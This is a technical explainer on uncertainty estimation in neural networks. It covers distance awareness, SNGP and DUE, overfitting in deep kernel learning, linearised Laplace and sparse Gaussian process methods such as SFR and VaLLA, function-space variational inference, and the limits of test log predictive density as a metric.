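Liu and colleagues argue that distance awareness is necessary for good uncertainty estimates. They begin by dividing all possible inputs into those within the domain that the training data cover and those outside it. For a weather chatbot, a sentence on any other subject lies outside that domain.

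They then assume that the loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest only when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. One example is the log score, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true class. Expected calibration error is not strictly proper, because uninformative forecasts can also score perfectly.

Liu and colleagues' crucial assumption is that the training data contain no information about the labels of inputs outside the domain. For these inputs, they therefore look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss over all possible labels. With three classes, a prediction of 80%, 10% and 10% has a worst-case log score of 2.30, because the true class may be one that received 10%. Equal probabilities give a score of 1.10 whichever class is true. Any other prediction gives some class less than a third and so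 has a higher worst-case loss. Liu and colleagues prove that equal probabilities also minimise the worst-case loss for a broad family of scoring rules.

The best prediction is therefore a mixture. If $\pi(x)$ is the probability that $x$ lies inside the domain and there are $K$ classes,

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi(x)\, p_{\text{in}}(y \mid x) + \bigl(1 - \pi(x)\bigr) \frac{1}{K},$$

where $p_{\text{in}}$ is the prediction learned from the training data. If $p_{\text{in}}$ gives one of three classes 90% and $\pi(x)$ is 0.6, that class gets 67%. To compute the mixture, a model must know $\pi(x)$, and Liu and colleagues infer that it needs a good notion of distance from the training data.

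This last inference is the weakest step. The formula requires the model to recognise whether an input belongs to the domain, but the model could do this without distance, for example by estimating how common such inputs are in the training data. The argument also does not determine which distance to use. Liu and colleagues assume a suitable one, under which sentences with similar meanings are close, but the proof does not construct it or show that a network can learn it.

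The assumption of an opponent is also stronger than many applications need. If a classifier trained to recognise trucks is given a pickup truck, there is good reason to favour "truck" over equal probabilities, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. The argument assumes that one of the known classes is correct, because the scoring rule covers only those classes. When a digit classifier is given a handwritten letter, no known class is correct, and equal probabilities are useful only as a signal to reject the input.

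### How SNGP works

Liu and colleagues built the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) on this argument. SNGP constrains the hidden layers and replaces the output layer.

The constraint relies on residual layers, which output $x + g(x)$, where $g(x)$ is a learned change to the input $x$. If $\lVert g(x) - g(x') \rVert \le a \lVert x - x' \rVert$ with $a$ below 1, this change can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs by at most a fraction $a$. One layer therefore multiplies distances by a factor between $1 - a$ and $1 + a$.

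To limit $a$, SNGP limits the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After every training step, it estimates this norm by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction the matrix stretches most. If the norm $\lambda$ exceeds a chosen limit $c$, SNGP multiplies the matrix by $c/\lambda$. For example, with a norm of 4 and a limit of 0.9, every weight shrinks to 22.5% of its value. The ReLU activation never increases distances, so the limit on the matrix also applies to $g$.

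The features then pass through a layer of random cosines,

$$\psi(x) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{M}}\, \cos\bigl(W h(x) + b\bigr).$$

The entries of $W$ come from a standard Gaussian and those of $b$ from a uniform distribution between 0 and $2\pi$, and training never changes them. The dot product $\psi(x) \cdot \psi(x')$ approximates the squared exponential kernel between the two feature vectors. This follows from the identity $2 \cos u \cos v = \cos(u - v) + \cos(u + v)$. The random shifts $b$ make the second term average to zero, and the first averages to $\exp(-\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert^2 / 2)$ over the Gaussian weights. With $M$ = 1,024 cosines, the number Liu and colleagues used in 2020, the approximate kernel value for two distant inputs has a standard deviation of about 0.03 around its true value of zero.

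The output is a weighted sum of the cosines, so SNGP is a Bayesian last layer with $\psi$ as its features. Gradient descent trains the output weights $\bar w$ together with the hidden layers. During the last pass through the training data, SNGP also computes the precision matrix of the Laplace approximation, as for an ordinary last layer but with $\psi$ in place of $\phi$. In principle the hidden layers should stay fixed during this pass, but Liu and colleagues found that letting them keep training made no significant difference.

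To predict, SNGP divides each score, or logit, by the same variance-dependent factor as the Laplace approximation for an ordinary last layer. Far from the data, ReLU features and their variance grow without limit, but the cosines keep the length of $\psi$ close to 1, so SNGP's variance levels off at its prior value. If that value is 1, the division only lowers the probability for a score of 4 from 98% to 97%. Most of the loss of confidence comes from the score itself, which is a weighted sum of kernel values between the input and the training points and falls towards zero as the input's features move away from theirs.

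A larger prior variance divides the scores by a larger number, much like the constant in temperature scaling. Liu and colleagues choose the prior variance on held-out familiar data. It generally had little effect on how well their networks detected unfamiliar inputs, probably because multiplying every variance by the same factor does not change how the inputs rank by variance.

### Deep kernel learning and DUE

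SNGP is a form of deep kernel learning, which applies a standard kernel to learned features to give the kernel $k(h(x), h(x'))$. A Bayesian last layer is the special case in which $k$ is a dot product. Many other versions use inducing points instead of random cosines. Training adjusts these points, which lie in the feature space, together with the network and the kernel by maximising a lower bound on the marginal likelihood.

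The choice between cosines and inducing points affects the error bars away from the data. A model with 1,024 cosines has only 1,024 weights for each output, and each cosine extends over the whole feature space, so enough data in one region can determine all the weights and make the variance small everywhere. van Amersfoort and colleagues showed this on a one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the training data. With 1,000 training points, SNGP had wide error bars in the gap, but with a million they were as narrow there as beside the data. Inducing points keep the original kernel, so the variance far from them returns to its prior value however large the dataset is. In the same experiment, the inducing-point model had about the same error bars in the gap at both dataset sizes.

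Their own method, deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), combines inducing points with residual layers and spectral normalisation. Before training, it clusters the features of a sample of inputs and places one inducing point at the centre of each cluster. It also sets the kernel's length scale, the distance over which correlations fade, to the average distance between those features. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, ten inducing points were enough because the network already clusters its features. One pass through the training data took 1 minute 47 seconds, versus 1 minute 43 seconds for the plain network. Earlier versions of deep kernel learning needed a separate phase of ordinary training first. One of them also reduced the features to 25 dimensions, which makes collapse more likely.

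### How the marginal likelihood overfits

Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021) found in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning* that training a deep kernel with the marginal likelihood can cause overfitting, even though that objective penalises complexity and is meant to prevent it. They fitted 200 points from a one-dimensional curve. A Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel gave a smooth fit, but a deep kernel with two hidden layers gave a jagged one that was badly wrong outside the data. A plain network with the same hidden layers overfitted less. The deep kernel had made the prior correlation between inputs close to 1 almost everywhere.

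To explain this, Ober and colleagues write the kernel as an overall variance $s$ times a second kernel, and the noise variance as a multiple of $s$ too. The covariance of the training outputs is then $s\hat C$, and the log marginal likelihood given earlier becomes

$$\log p(Y) = -\frac{N}{2} \log s - \frac{1}{2} \log |\hat C| - \frac{1}{2s} Y^\top \hat C^{-1} Y + \text{constant}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s = Y^\top \hat C^{-1} Y / N$. The last term, which measures fit, then equals $-N/2$ for any kernel. In the experiment with 200 points, it settled near −100 in every run. Ober and colleagues conclude that training improves the objective mainly by reducing $\log |\hat C|$, most easily by correlating the points. For two points with correlation $\rho$ and no noise, $|\hat C|$ is $1 - \rho^2$, which approaches zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. A standard kernel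 has too few adjustable values to correlate the points this way without worsening the fit, but a network has thousands. van Amersfoort and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain feature collapse.

Four of the researchers who developed deep kernel learning dispute the derivation. Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, point out that the best value of $s$ depends on the kernel. Substituting it leaves, apart from constants,

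$$-\frac{N}{2} \log\left( \frac{Y^\top \hat C^{-1} Y}{N} \right) - \frac{1}{2} \log |\hat C|,$$

and the first term still measures fit. Two points without noise show what difference this makes. If both outputs are 1, the expression equals $\frac{1}{2} \log \frac{1 + \rho}{1 - \rho}$, which is 2.65 at a correlation of 0.99. If the outputs are 1 and −1, it has the opposite sign and equals −2.65. The objective therefore rewards correlation between points with similar outputs and penalises it between points with opposite outputs.

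Wilson and colleagues are right about the algebra, and their correction undermines the general claim that the objective favours correlating all points. But the network still has an incentive to collapse features, because it can improve the objective by merging inputs that share an output. Their reply also contains no new experiments to counter those of Ober and colleagues, in which the runs with less correlation reached a lower marginal likelihood.

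The overfitting also appeared on real data. Ober and colleagues trained deep kernels to estimate age from 23,708 photographs of faces. Increasing the batch used in each training step from 100 to 200 photographs improved the training objective from 1.03 to 1.43. The age estimates for new faces became slightly more accurate, but the average log density of the true ages under the model fell from −4.7 to −10.4, which indicates much worse error bars. Ober and colleagues attribute much of the practical success of deep kernel learning to the noise that small batches add to training.

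They also tried averaging over many plausible settings of the hidden weights. This removed the overfitting on the one-dimensional curve, but it requires storing many copies of the network and running them all for every prediction. Wilson and colleagues suggest less demanding remedies, such as training the network normally and then freezing it, penalising large weights, or maximising the probability of one part of the data given the rest.

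### Does spectral normalisation prevent collapse?

The mathematical guarantee is weak for deep networks because the factors multiply from layer to layer. With $a = 0.5$ and ten residual layers, the features of two inputs could be anywhere from 0.001 to 58 times as far apart as the inputs themselves. The limits used in practice are often looser. Van Amersfoort and colleagues set $c$ to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy, but the proof gives no lower limit when $c$ is above 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations, can also stretch distances, by a factor of up to about 12 in the networks they measured. DUE limits this factor too, whereas SNGP constrains only the convolutions.

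No setting of $c$ could preserve every distance. DUE reduces the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph to 640 features, so some different images must share the same features. Liu and colleagues accept that strict preservation is impossible and also consider it undesirable, because a network allowed to change its input only slightly cannot learn much.

The constraint also applies to distances between raw inputs, which may not reflect meaning. Shifting a photograph of a striped shirt slightly to one side changes most of its pixels but not its subject, while adding "not" to a sentence changes one word and reverses the meaning. Liu and colleagues prove that a limit on raw distance still implies some limit on distance in meaning, but this guarantee is weakest when a small change to the input changes the meaning a lot. If "not" moves a sentence 50 times as far in meaning as in wording, the guaranteed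 separation relative to meaning is 50 times smaller than if the two distances were equal. For images, *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) shows that residual networks approximately preserve distances between the low-frequency parts of their inputs, which are roughly blurred versions of the images. Unfamiliar images that differ from familiar ones only in fine texture may therefore still collapse.

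Experiments have given mixed results. van Amersfoort and colleagues trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and measured how often each gave higher uncertainty to an unfamiliar image, a photograph of a house number, than to a familiar one. Without constraints, one method did so 50% of the time, which is no better than chance, and the other did so 88% of the time. With residual layers and spectral normalisation, both reached 96%. But the unconstrained networks had a different architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalisation.

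Liu and colleagues isolated the effect of spectral normalisation by removing it from SNGP and leaving the rest unchanged. In the 2020 paper, this raised the expected calibration error on corrupted CIFAR-10 images from 0.090 to 0.175. In the 2022 paper, it raised the error only from 0.099 to 0.100, and the rate for house numbers was 96% with or without spectral normalisation. The Gaussian process layer accounted for nearly all of the improvement over a plain network in these later results.

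If the constraint prevented collapse, a stronger one should give better uncertainty estimates. Postels, Segu and colleagues tested this in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) by training digit classifiers with constraints of different strengths and then rotating the test digits. Stronger constraints had no clear benefit in SNGP or in two other methods that aim to preserve distance. They clearly helped only in a method that trains the network to reconstruct its input from its features. This training discourages the network from discarding information, but it doesn't rely on any measure of distance between inputs.

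Collapse also occurs with other remedies for overconfidence. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) identifies two forms of collapse in networks trained with logit normalisation, which rescales the scores to a fixed length during training.

Postels and colleagues suspect that distance-based constraints fail on images because straight-line distance between pixel values means little. This would fit the results on simple two-dimensional problems, where straight-line distance is meaningful. On the two crescents, Liu and colleagues found that much of the uncertainty from a Gaussian process layer alone still depended on the class boundary, whereas adding spectral normalisation produced error bars close to those of a Gaussian process fitted directly to the inputs.

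## How can a trained network be rewritten as a sparse Gaussian process?

A Bayesian last layer treats the hidden layers as fixed. The alternative is to give every weight a distribution and approximate the network, near its trained weights, by a function that is linear in all the weights. Bayesian linear regression then applies again, with one feature per weight, and gives a Gaussian process. The exact process is too large to compute for most networks, so researchers summarise it with inducing points.

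### Linearising all the weights

Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and let $J(x)$ be the row of derivatives of the network's output at $x$ with respect to each weight, taken at $w^*$. To first order, changing the weights to $w$ changes the output to

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{w^*}(x) + J(x)(w - w^*).$$

The right-hand side is still a complicated function of the input, but it is linear in the weights. For a classifier, each class score has its own row of derivatives.

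A Laplace approximation needs the curvature of the loss at $w^*$. For each training point, the chain rule splits this curvature into two parts. One is $b_n J(x_n)^\top J(x_n)$, where $b_n$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the network's output. The other contains the second derivatives of the network itself. The Gauss-Newton approximation drops this other part, which is zero for a linear model and small at points that the network already fits well. If $\delta$ is the prior precision, the covariance $\Sigma$ of the weights then satisfies

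$$\Sigma^{-1} = \delta I + \sum_n b_n\, J(x_n)^\top J(x_n).$$

For regression, $b_n$ is $1/\sigma^2$, and for two classes it is $p_n(1 - p_n)$. The formula is the same as the last-layer one, with $J(x_n)$ in place of the features. The linearised Laplace approximation predicts with the linear model, so the output at $x$ has mean $f_{w^*}(x)$ and variance $J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top$. So in regression, it adds error bars without changing the network's predictions.

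Using the linear model for prediction matters a great deal, because the Gaussian can include weights that make the original network's output useless. Scannell, Mereu and colleagues (2024), in *Function-Space Parameterization of Neural Networks for Sequential Learning*, compared the linear model with the original network on images of clothing in ten classes. When they put weights drawn from the Gaussian into the original network, accuracy was about 10%, no better than guessing. With the linear model, it was 65% or 85%, depending on how they simplified the covariance. The plain network reached 92%. They did not retune the prior precision after training, which may have made both versions of the Laplace approximation perform worse than they could have.

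The Gaussian process appears once the prior over weights is translated into a prior over outputs. If each weight has a prior variance of $1/\delta$, the covariance between the linear model's outputs at two inputs is

$$\kappa(x, x') = \frac{1}{\delta}\, J(x) J(x')^\top.$$

This is the neural tangent kernel, here scaled by the prior precision. It is large when the same small changes to the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. A standard matrix identity rewrites the predictive variance in terms of it:

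$$J(x)\Sigma J(x)^\top = \kappa(x, x) - k^\top (K + D^{-1})^{-1} k,$$

where $k$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the training points, $K$ holds those among the training points, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the values $b_n$. *Approximate Inference Turns Deep Networks into Gaussian Processes* (2019) was an early demonstration that a Gaussian approximation over a network's weights corresponds to Gaussian process regression.

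The last-layer model is the special case that keeps only the derivatives of the output with respect to the output weights. Each derivative is the feature that the weight multiplies, so the kernel is again $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')/\delta$. The linearisation is exact because the output is linear in these weights.

The derivatives for the hidden weights can reveal inputs that the last layer cannot tell apart. Consider a network with two inputs and one hidden unit,

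$$f(x) = v \max\{0,\; u_1 x_1 + u_2 x_2\},$$

with trained weights $v = 2$, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 0$. The network ignores $x_2$, so the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) both have a feature value of 1, like the tomato and the fire engine. Suppose that four training points lie at (1, 0), the prior precision is 1 and the noise variance is 0.25. A Bayesian last layer gives both inputs an epistemic variance of 1/17, or about 0.06. The derivatives with respect to $v$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are (1, 2, 0) at the first input and (1, 2, 2) at the second. The linearised network therefore has a variance of 0.06 at (1, 0) but 4.06 at (1, 1), because no training point constrains $u_2$.

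This protection fails at (−1, 5), where the hidden unit is inactive, so every derivative is zero and so is the variance. In a large network, the hidden units are rarely all inactive at once, but the kernel still depends on the trained weights and is not guaranteed to fall steadily with distance the way a squared exponential kernel does.

The other obstacle is size. A small image classifier called ResNet-20 has 272,474 weights, so their covariance matrix would have 74 billion entries and take up about 594 gigabytes in double precision. The Gaussian process form replaces this with a matrix that has one row and one column for each combination of training point and class. For 50,000 photographs in ten classes, that matrix would take up 2 terabytes.

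Most users therefore simplify the covariance. *Laplace Redux* (2021) introduced a software library with the common simplifications, including giving a distribution to only some of the weights. A diagonal covariance ignores all correlations between weights, while a Kronecker-factored one keeps some correlations within each layer. *Accelerated Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Deng, Zhou and Zhu, 2022) instead approximates the kernel, using a sample of the training points.

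### How SFR summarises the data

Scannell and colleagues' method, Sparse Function-space Representation (SFR), converts a trained network into a sparse Gaussian process in a single pass through the data.

SFR first changes the linearisation. It drops the offset $f_{w^*}(x) - J(x)w^*$, which doesn't depend on $w$, from the first-order expansion and uses $f_w(x) \approx J(x)w$. Since the prior over the weights has mean zero, the Gaussian process prior does too. The data alone then determine the posterior mean, so new data can change it. In the linearised Laplace approximation, the posterior mean is the network's own output, which leaves no direct way to revise it when new data arrive.

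SFR then computes two numbers for each training point, which Scannell and colleagues call dual parameters. They are the first derivative of the log likelihood with respect to the network's output, and minus the second derivative:

$$a_i = \frac{\partial \log p(y_i \mid f)}{\partial f}, \qquad b_i = -\frac{\partial^2 \log p(y_i \mid f)}{\partial f^2}, \qquad \text{both at } f = f_{w^*}(x_i).$$

The values $b_i$ are the same curvatures as in the linearised Laplace approximation. In regression, $a_i$ is the remaining error divided by the noise variance, and in two-class classification it is $y_i - p_i$. If the network gives an image's correct class a probability of 99%, $a_i$ has magnitude 0.01, so the image has little influence on the mean.

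The values $a_i$ are enough to give the mean because of how training ends. Ordinary weight decay adds $\frac{\delta}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$ to the loss. At a minimum, its gradient balances that of the data, so $\delta w^* = \sum_i a_i J(x_i)^\top$. Multiplying both sides by $J(x)/\delta$ gives

$$J(x) w^* = \sum_i \kappa(x, x_i)\, a_i.$$

The prediction is therefore a sum of kernel values, weighted by how strongly each training point still pulls on the output.

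However, $J(x)w^*$ may differ from the network's prediction. The two are equal when $w^*$ includes only the output weights. For a ReLU network without constant terms, $J(x)w^*$ is the network's output multiplied by its number of weight layers. In the example above, the network's output at (1, 0) is 2, but $J(x)w^*$ is 4. In a classifier, this multiplication would preserve the predicted class but inflate the confidence. Scannell and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the network's output as the mean. On images, both versions were about as accurate as the original network.

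The final step compresses the $N$ pairs of dual parameters onto $M$ inducing points $Z$, which SFR draws at random from the training inputs. If $k_Z(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and the inducing points, SFR stores the sums

$$a_Z = \sum_{i=1}^N k_Z(x_i)\, a_i, \qquad B_Z = \sum_{i=1}^N b_i\, k_Z(x_i)\, k_Z(x_i)^\top.$$

With $K_{ZZ}$ for the kernel matrix of the inducing points, the prediction at $x$ has mean and variance

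$$k_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1} a_Z, \qquad \kappa(x, x) - k_Z(x)^\top \left[ K_{ZZ}^{-1} - (K_{ZZ} + B_Z)^{-1} \right] k_Z(x).$$

SFR computes both sums over the whole dataset, whereas a simpler approach keeps $M$ training points and discards the rest. In the earlier example of four training points at (1, 0) with the last-layer kernel, one inducing point at the same place gives $K_{ZZ} = 1$ and $B_Z = 16$, so the variance is 1/17, the exact answer. Keeping only one of the four points gives 1/5, more than three times the exact value. In Scannell and colleagues' tests on eight small classification datasets, SFR's predictions deteriorated less than a subset's as $M$ fell from 100% to 1% of the data.

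Building $B_Z$ takes about $NM^2$ operations, and inverting the $M \times M$ matrices takes about $M^3$. With 50,000 training points and 2,048 inducing points, $NM^2$ is about $2 \times 10^{11}$ for each output, compared with about $10^{14}$ for the exact Gaussian process. The method also needs derivatives of the network at every training point. A classifier needs separate sums for each class, and SFR treats the classes as independent. Scannell and colleagues had to switch from single to double precision for these steps because of numerical problems that they attribute to the matrix inversions.

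### Adding data without retraining

SFR's stored quantities, like those of a Bayesian last layer, are sums over the data, so SFR can include a new observation by computing its two dual parameters and adding its terms to $a_Z$ and $B_Z$. Scannell and colleagues trained networks on part of each of three regression datasets and then added the remaining training data this way. The updates took 0.02 to 0.82 seconds, compared with 7 to 31 seconds for retraining from scratch. They lowered the average negative log density of the true test outputs (NLPD, where lower is better) to within 0.03 of the retrained network's value on every dataset.

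In initial experiments on images, the updates did not improve predictions. Scannell and colleagues think this is because the updates need the kernel to be accurate away from the original training data. A squared exponential kernel behaves the same way everywhere because it is stationary, meaning that the covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs. The neural tangent kernel need not be stationary. They also note that the linearisation becomes outdated, because SFR computes the derivatives at weights that reflect only the old data.

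Another weakness of the published update is that, for Gaussian noise, it computes the change to $a_Z$ from the prediction error before the update, when it should use the error that remains afterwards. The change to $B_Z$ is correct. Suppose a Gaussian process with no data, a prior variance of 4 and a noise variance of 1 observes an output of 1. The exact prediction at that input becomes 0.8, which equals the remaining error of 0.2 multiplied by 4. The published update instead multiplies the original error of 1 by 4 and predicts 4. The good regression results may therefore depend on implementation details that the formula leaves out.

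The stored summary is also useful in continual learning, where a network learns a series of tasks without access to data from earlier tasks and tends to forget those tasks. Scannell and colleagues penalised the network for changing its outputs at the inducing points of earlier tasks, with larger penalties where more data had supported those outputs. They tested this on handwritten digits that arrived two classes at a time, with 40 stored points per task. Final accuracy was 89.2%, compared with 85.3% for the best existing method they tried. But a version that penalised all changes equally reached 87.5%, so more of the gain came from storing old outputs than from the Gaussian process's weighting of them.

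### Fitting the variances by a second optimisation

Ortega, Rodríguez Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2023), in *Variational Linearized Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Deep Learning*, keep the network's output as the mean and use gradient descent to fit the variance. Their method, VaLLA, also uses the neural tangent kernel and inducing points. It relies on a form of sparse Gaussian process in which the mean and the variance have separate inducing points. Given enough of them, the mean can come as close as desired to any function that the kernel can represent. VaLLA assumes that the trained network is such a function, or nearly so, and substitutes the network's output directly. Only the variance then needs fitting:

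$$v(x) = \kappa(x, x) - k_Z(x)^\top (A^{-1} + K_{ZZ})^{-1} k_Z(x),$$

where $A$ is an adjustable $M \times M$ matrix.

For regression, Ortega and colleagues derive the best $A$ under the usual variational objective, which in SFR's notation is $K_{ZZ}^{-1} B_Z K_{ZZ}^{-1}$. Substituting it gives exactly SFR's variance. With the same kernel, noise variance and inducing points, a second optimisation under that objective therefore cannot improve on SFR's single pass. However, it can move the inducing points, choose the prior variance and use small batches, so that the computation per step does not grow with the dataset.

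Choosing the prior variance turned out to be difficult. With a fixed mean, the part of the usual objective that depends on the data is

$$\sum_i \left[ \log \mathcal{N}\bigl(y_i \mid f_{w^*}(x_i), \sigma^2\bigr) - \frac{v(x_i)}{2\sigma^2} \right].$$

In an ordinary Gaussian process, a very small prior variance prevents the mean from fitting the data. Here the mean does not depend on the prior variance, so shrinking the variance to zero only improves the objective.

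VaLLA therefore averages the likelihood over the Gaussian process before taking the logarithm, which gives $\log \mathcal{N}(y_i \mid f_{w^*}(x_i), \sigma^2 + v(x_i))$. If the network's error at a point is 2 and the noise variance is 1, the original expression is largest at $v = 0$, but this one is largest at $v = 3$, where the total variance equals the squared error. The change prevents collapse, but it also makes $v$ depend on the training errors. Noise that varies between inputs can then raise $v$, which would no longer measure only epistemic uncertainty. VaLLA can also overfit, so Ortega and colleagues use validation data to stop the optimisation early.

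The same group later replaced the neural tangent kernel with a universal kernel in *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning* (Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato, 2024). Weighted sums of a universal kernel's values, such as those of the squared exponential kernel, can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. A Gaussian process with this kernel can therefore have a mean arbitrarily close to the network's output, so the method doesn't need VaLLA's assumption about the network. It also avoids derivatives of the network, so each step takes much less computation.

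| Method | Mean | Kernel | Work after training the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised Laplace | Network's output | Neural tangent | Compute and invert a large matrix |
| SFR | Weighted sum of kernel values | Neural tangent | One pass through the data |
| VaLLA | Network's output | Neural tangent | Gradient descent on variances and prior |
| Fixed-mean Gaussian process | Network's output | Chosen by the user | Gradient descent on variances and kernel |

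### Scaling to larger networks

VaLLA has to compute kernel values from derivatives with respect to every weight, and its developers found it infeasible on ImageNet, which has over a million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The fixed-mean method does run on ImageNet. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Ortega and colleagues applied it to five trained networks with up to 60 million weights. For the 26-million-weight ResNet-50, the expected calibration error fell from 0.037 to 0.018, but the average negative log probability of the correct class barely changed, from 0.962 to 0.958. Fitting took about seven hours, and predictions for the test set took 1,100 seconds, compared with 495 for the plain network. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which takes far less computation.

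Because the method doesn't need access to the weights, it can add uncertainty estimates to a model that users can only query. Ortega and colleagues tried this with CLIP, a model that matches images to text descriptions, using a dot-product kernel on CLIP's image features. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 88.7% to 89.1%, but expected calibration error also rose, from 0.011 to 0.039. On a version of the task with 100 classes, the calibration error quadrupled.

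Being able to choose the kernel also means that users can choose a poor one. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the fixed-mean method was worse than VaLLA at distinguishing CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images of house numbers. Ortega and colleagues attribute this to their kernel, which combined a squared exponential kernel on the images with a dot product of the network's features. A neural tangent kernel would have avoided this choice but taken more computation.

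Other recent work aims to describe uncertainty throughout a network with less computation. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) replaces the network's activation functions with Gaussian processes. Each one's posterior mean equals the original activation function, so the network's predictions stay the same, and the variances have a closed form. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues compress the neural tangent kernel's features into a smaller set.

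### Variational inference over functions

All of these methods start from a trained network. Function-space variational inference instead trains a distribution over networks, using a prior over functions. Weights are an awkward place to put a prior, because few people have beliefs about the value of a single weight, and swapping two hidden units changes the weights without changing the function. A Gaussian process prior can express beliefs about the function itself, for example that it varies smoothly. If $P$ is the prior over functions and $Q$ is the distribution that the network produces, training maximises

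$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log p(Y \mid f)\right] - \mathrm{KL}(Q \,\Vert\, P).$$

*Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space* (Burt, Ober and colleagues, 2020) proved that the KL divergence in this objective is infinite in many cases of interest. The KL divergence between two distributions over functions is the supremum of the divergences between their values at finite sets of inputs. It is infinite if $Q$ gives positive probability to an event that has zero probability under $P$.

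The divergence is infinite when the set of outputs a network can produce has zero probability under the Gaussian process prior. For example, a model with one weight, $f(x) = wx$, always makes $f(2)$ exactly twice $f(1)$. Under a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel, the two values have a correlation of 0.61, but the probability that one is exactly twice the other is zero. A network with a million weights has the same problem at a million and one inputs, because its possible outputs there form a surface with zero volume in the space of all combinations. Burt and colleagues proved that the divergence is infinite for essentially all common networks when the prior is a Gaussian process with infinitely many independent features. The objective then equals minus infinity for every setting of the network, so it cannot rank them.

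Burt and colleagues point out that models with finitely many random cosines, such as the output layer of SNGP, can approximate a Gaussian process well even though the KL divergence is infinite. Sparse Gaussian processes avoid the infinite divergence because, once the values at the $M$ inducing points are known, the approximation and the prior give the same distribution for the rest of the function. The divergence then depends only on how their distributions over those $M$ values differ.

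An earlier 2018 method by Sun and colleagues kept the objective finite by averaging the divergence over random finite sets of inputs. This average is never larger than the true divergence, so the prior has too little influence. Burt and colleagues tested this approach on Bayesian linear regression, where the exact posterior is available. With 40 noisy points from a model with 20 features, the approximation overfitted even though it could have represented the exact posterior.

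Later work avoids the problem in two ways. *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) derives both the prior and the approximation from the same network architecture. The divergence between functions then cannot exceed the divergence between weights, as Burt and colleagues had also noted, and the divergence between weights is finite for ordinary Gaussians. But the prior must be one that the network can produce, which excludes a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. Even two ReLU networks with one hidden layer have an infinite divergence if their widths differ.

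*Regularized KL-Divergence for Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian neural networks* (2024) instead replaces the divergence with a regularised version that stays finite. In the one-weight example, adding a little independent noise to the function values under both distributions would keep the divergence finite, because $f(2)$ would no longer be exactly twice $f(1)$. But less noise makes the divergence larger, so the amount of noise partly determines how strongly the prior influences the network.

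## What does test log predictive density measure, and when does it mislead?

Researchers usually compare these methods by test log predictive density, the average log probability or log density that a model gives to the true outputs of test data. For $N$ test points, it is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p(y_n \mid x_n, \mathcal{D}), \qquad p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw,$$

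where $\mathcal{D}$ is the training data and $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$ is the model's distribution over weights. Its negative is the NLPD, so a higher score means a lower NLPD. A plain network has only one set of weights, so the integral reduces to a single prediction.

Test log predictive density averages the predicted probabilities over weights before taking the logarithm. Suppose two equally plausible networks give the correct class 90% and 10%. The averaged probability is 50%, which scores −0.69. Averaging the two logarithms instead gives −1.20, which penalises disagreement between the networks. As with VaLLA's training objective, averaging the logarithms would favour zero epistemic variance in regression with a fixed mean. Both quantities are called negative log-likelihood. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Genomics Applications* (2026) averages probabilities over 100 passes through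 a network before taking the logarithm, whereas *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026) averages the logarithms.

### Why researchers use it

The score is strictly proper. If the output's true distribution is $p$ and the model predicts $q$, the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(y)] = \mathbb{E}_p[\log p(y)] - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q).$$

The KL divergence is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, so the true distribution has the highest expected score. The score also distinguishes between the two perfectly calibrated rain forecasters described earlier. The one who announces 30% every day scores −0.61 on average, and the one who announces either 90% or 10% scores −0.33.

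This guarantee applies to new data. A network that maximises the same quantity on its training data can become overconfident, as *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) points out.

In regression, the log predictive density depends on the units of the output, because a density is a probability per unit. Converting lengths from metres to centimetres divides every density by 100 and lowers every model's score by 4.6. Differences between models on one dataset stay the same, but scores from different datasets cannot be compared. Densities can also exceed 1, so the NLPD can be negative. Scannell and colleagues report an NLPD of −0.153 for SFR on a large dataset of household electricity use.

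Rounded data can make the score meaningless. If a dataset records ages in whole years, a model can raise its score without limit by placing ever narrower spikes of density on the whole numbers. *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* (Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) lists this among the known problems.

### How a few errors can dominate

For a Gaussian prediction with standard deviation $s$ that misses the true output by $e$, the score is

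$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log 2\pi - \log s - \frac{e^2}{2s^2}.$$

| Error | Score with $s = 0.5$ | Score with $s = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.25 | −1.61 |
| 2 | −8.23 | −2.11 |

The confident model gains 1.4 on a small error and loses 6.1 on a large one. Its average is therefore higher as long as fewer than about 18% of errors are large, even though an error of 2 is four times its standard deviation.

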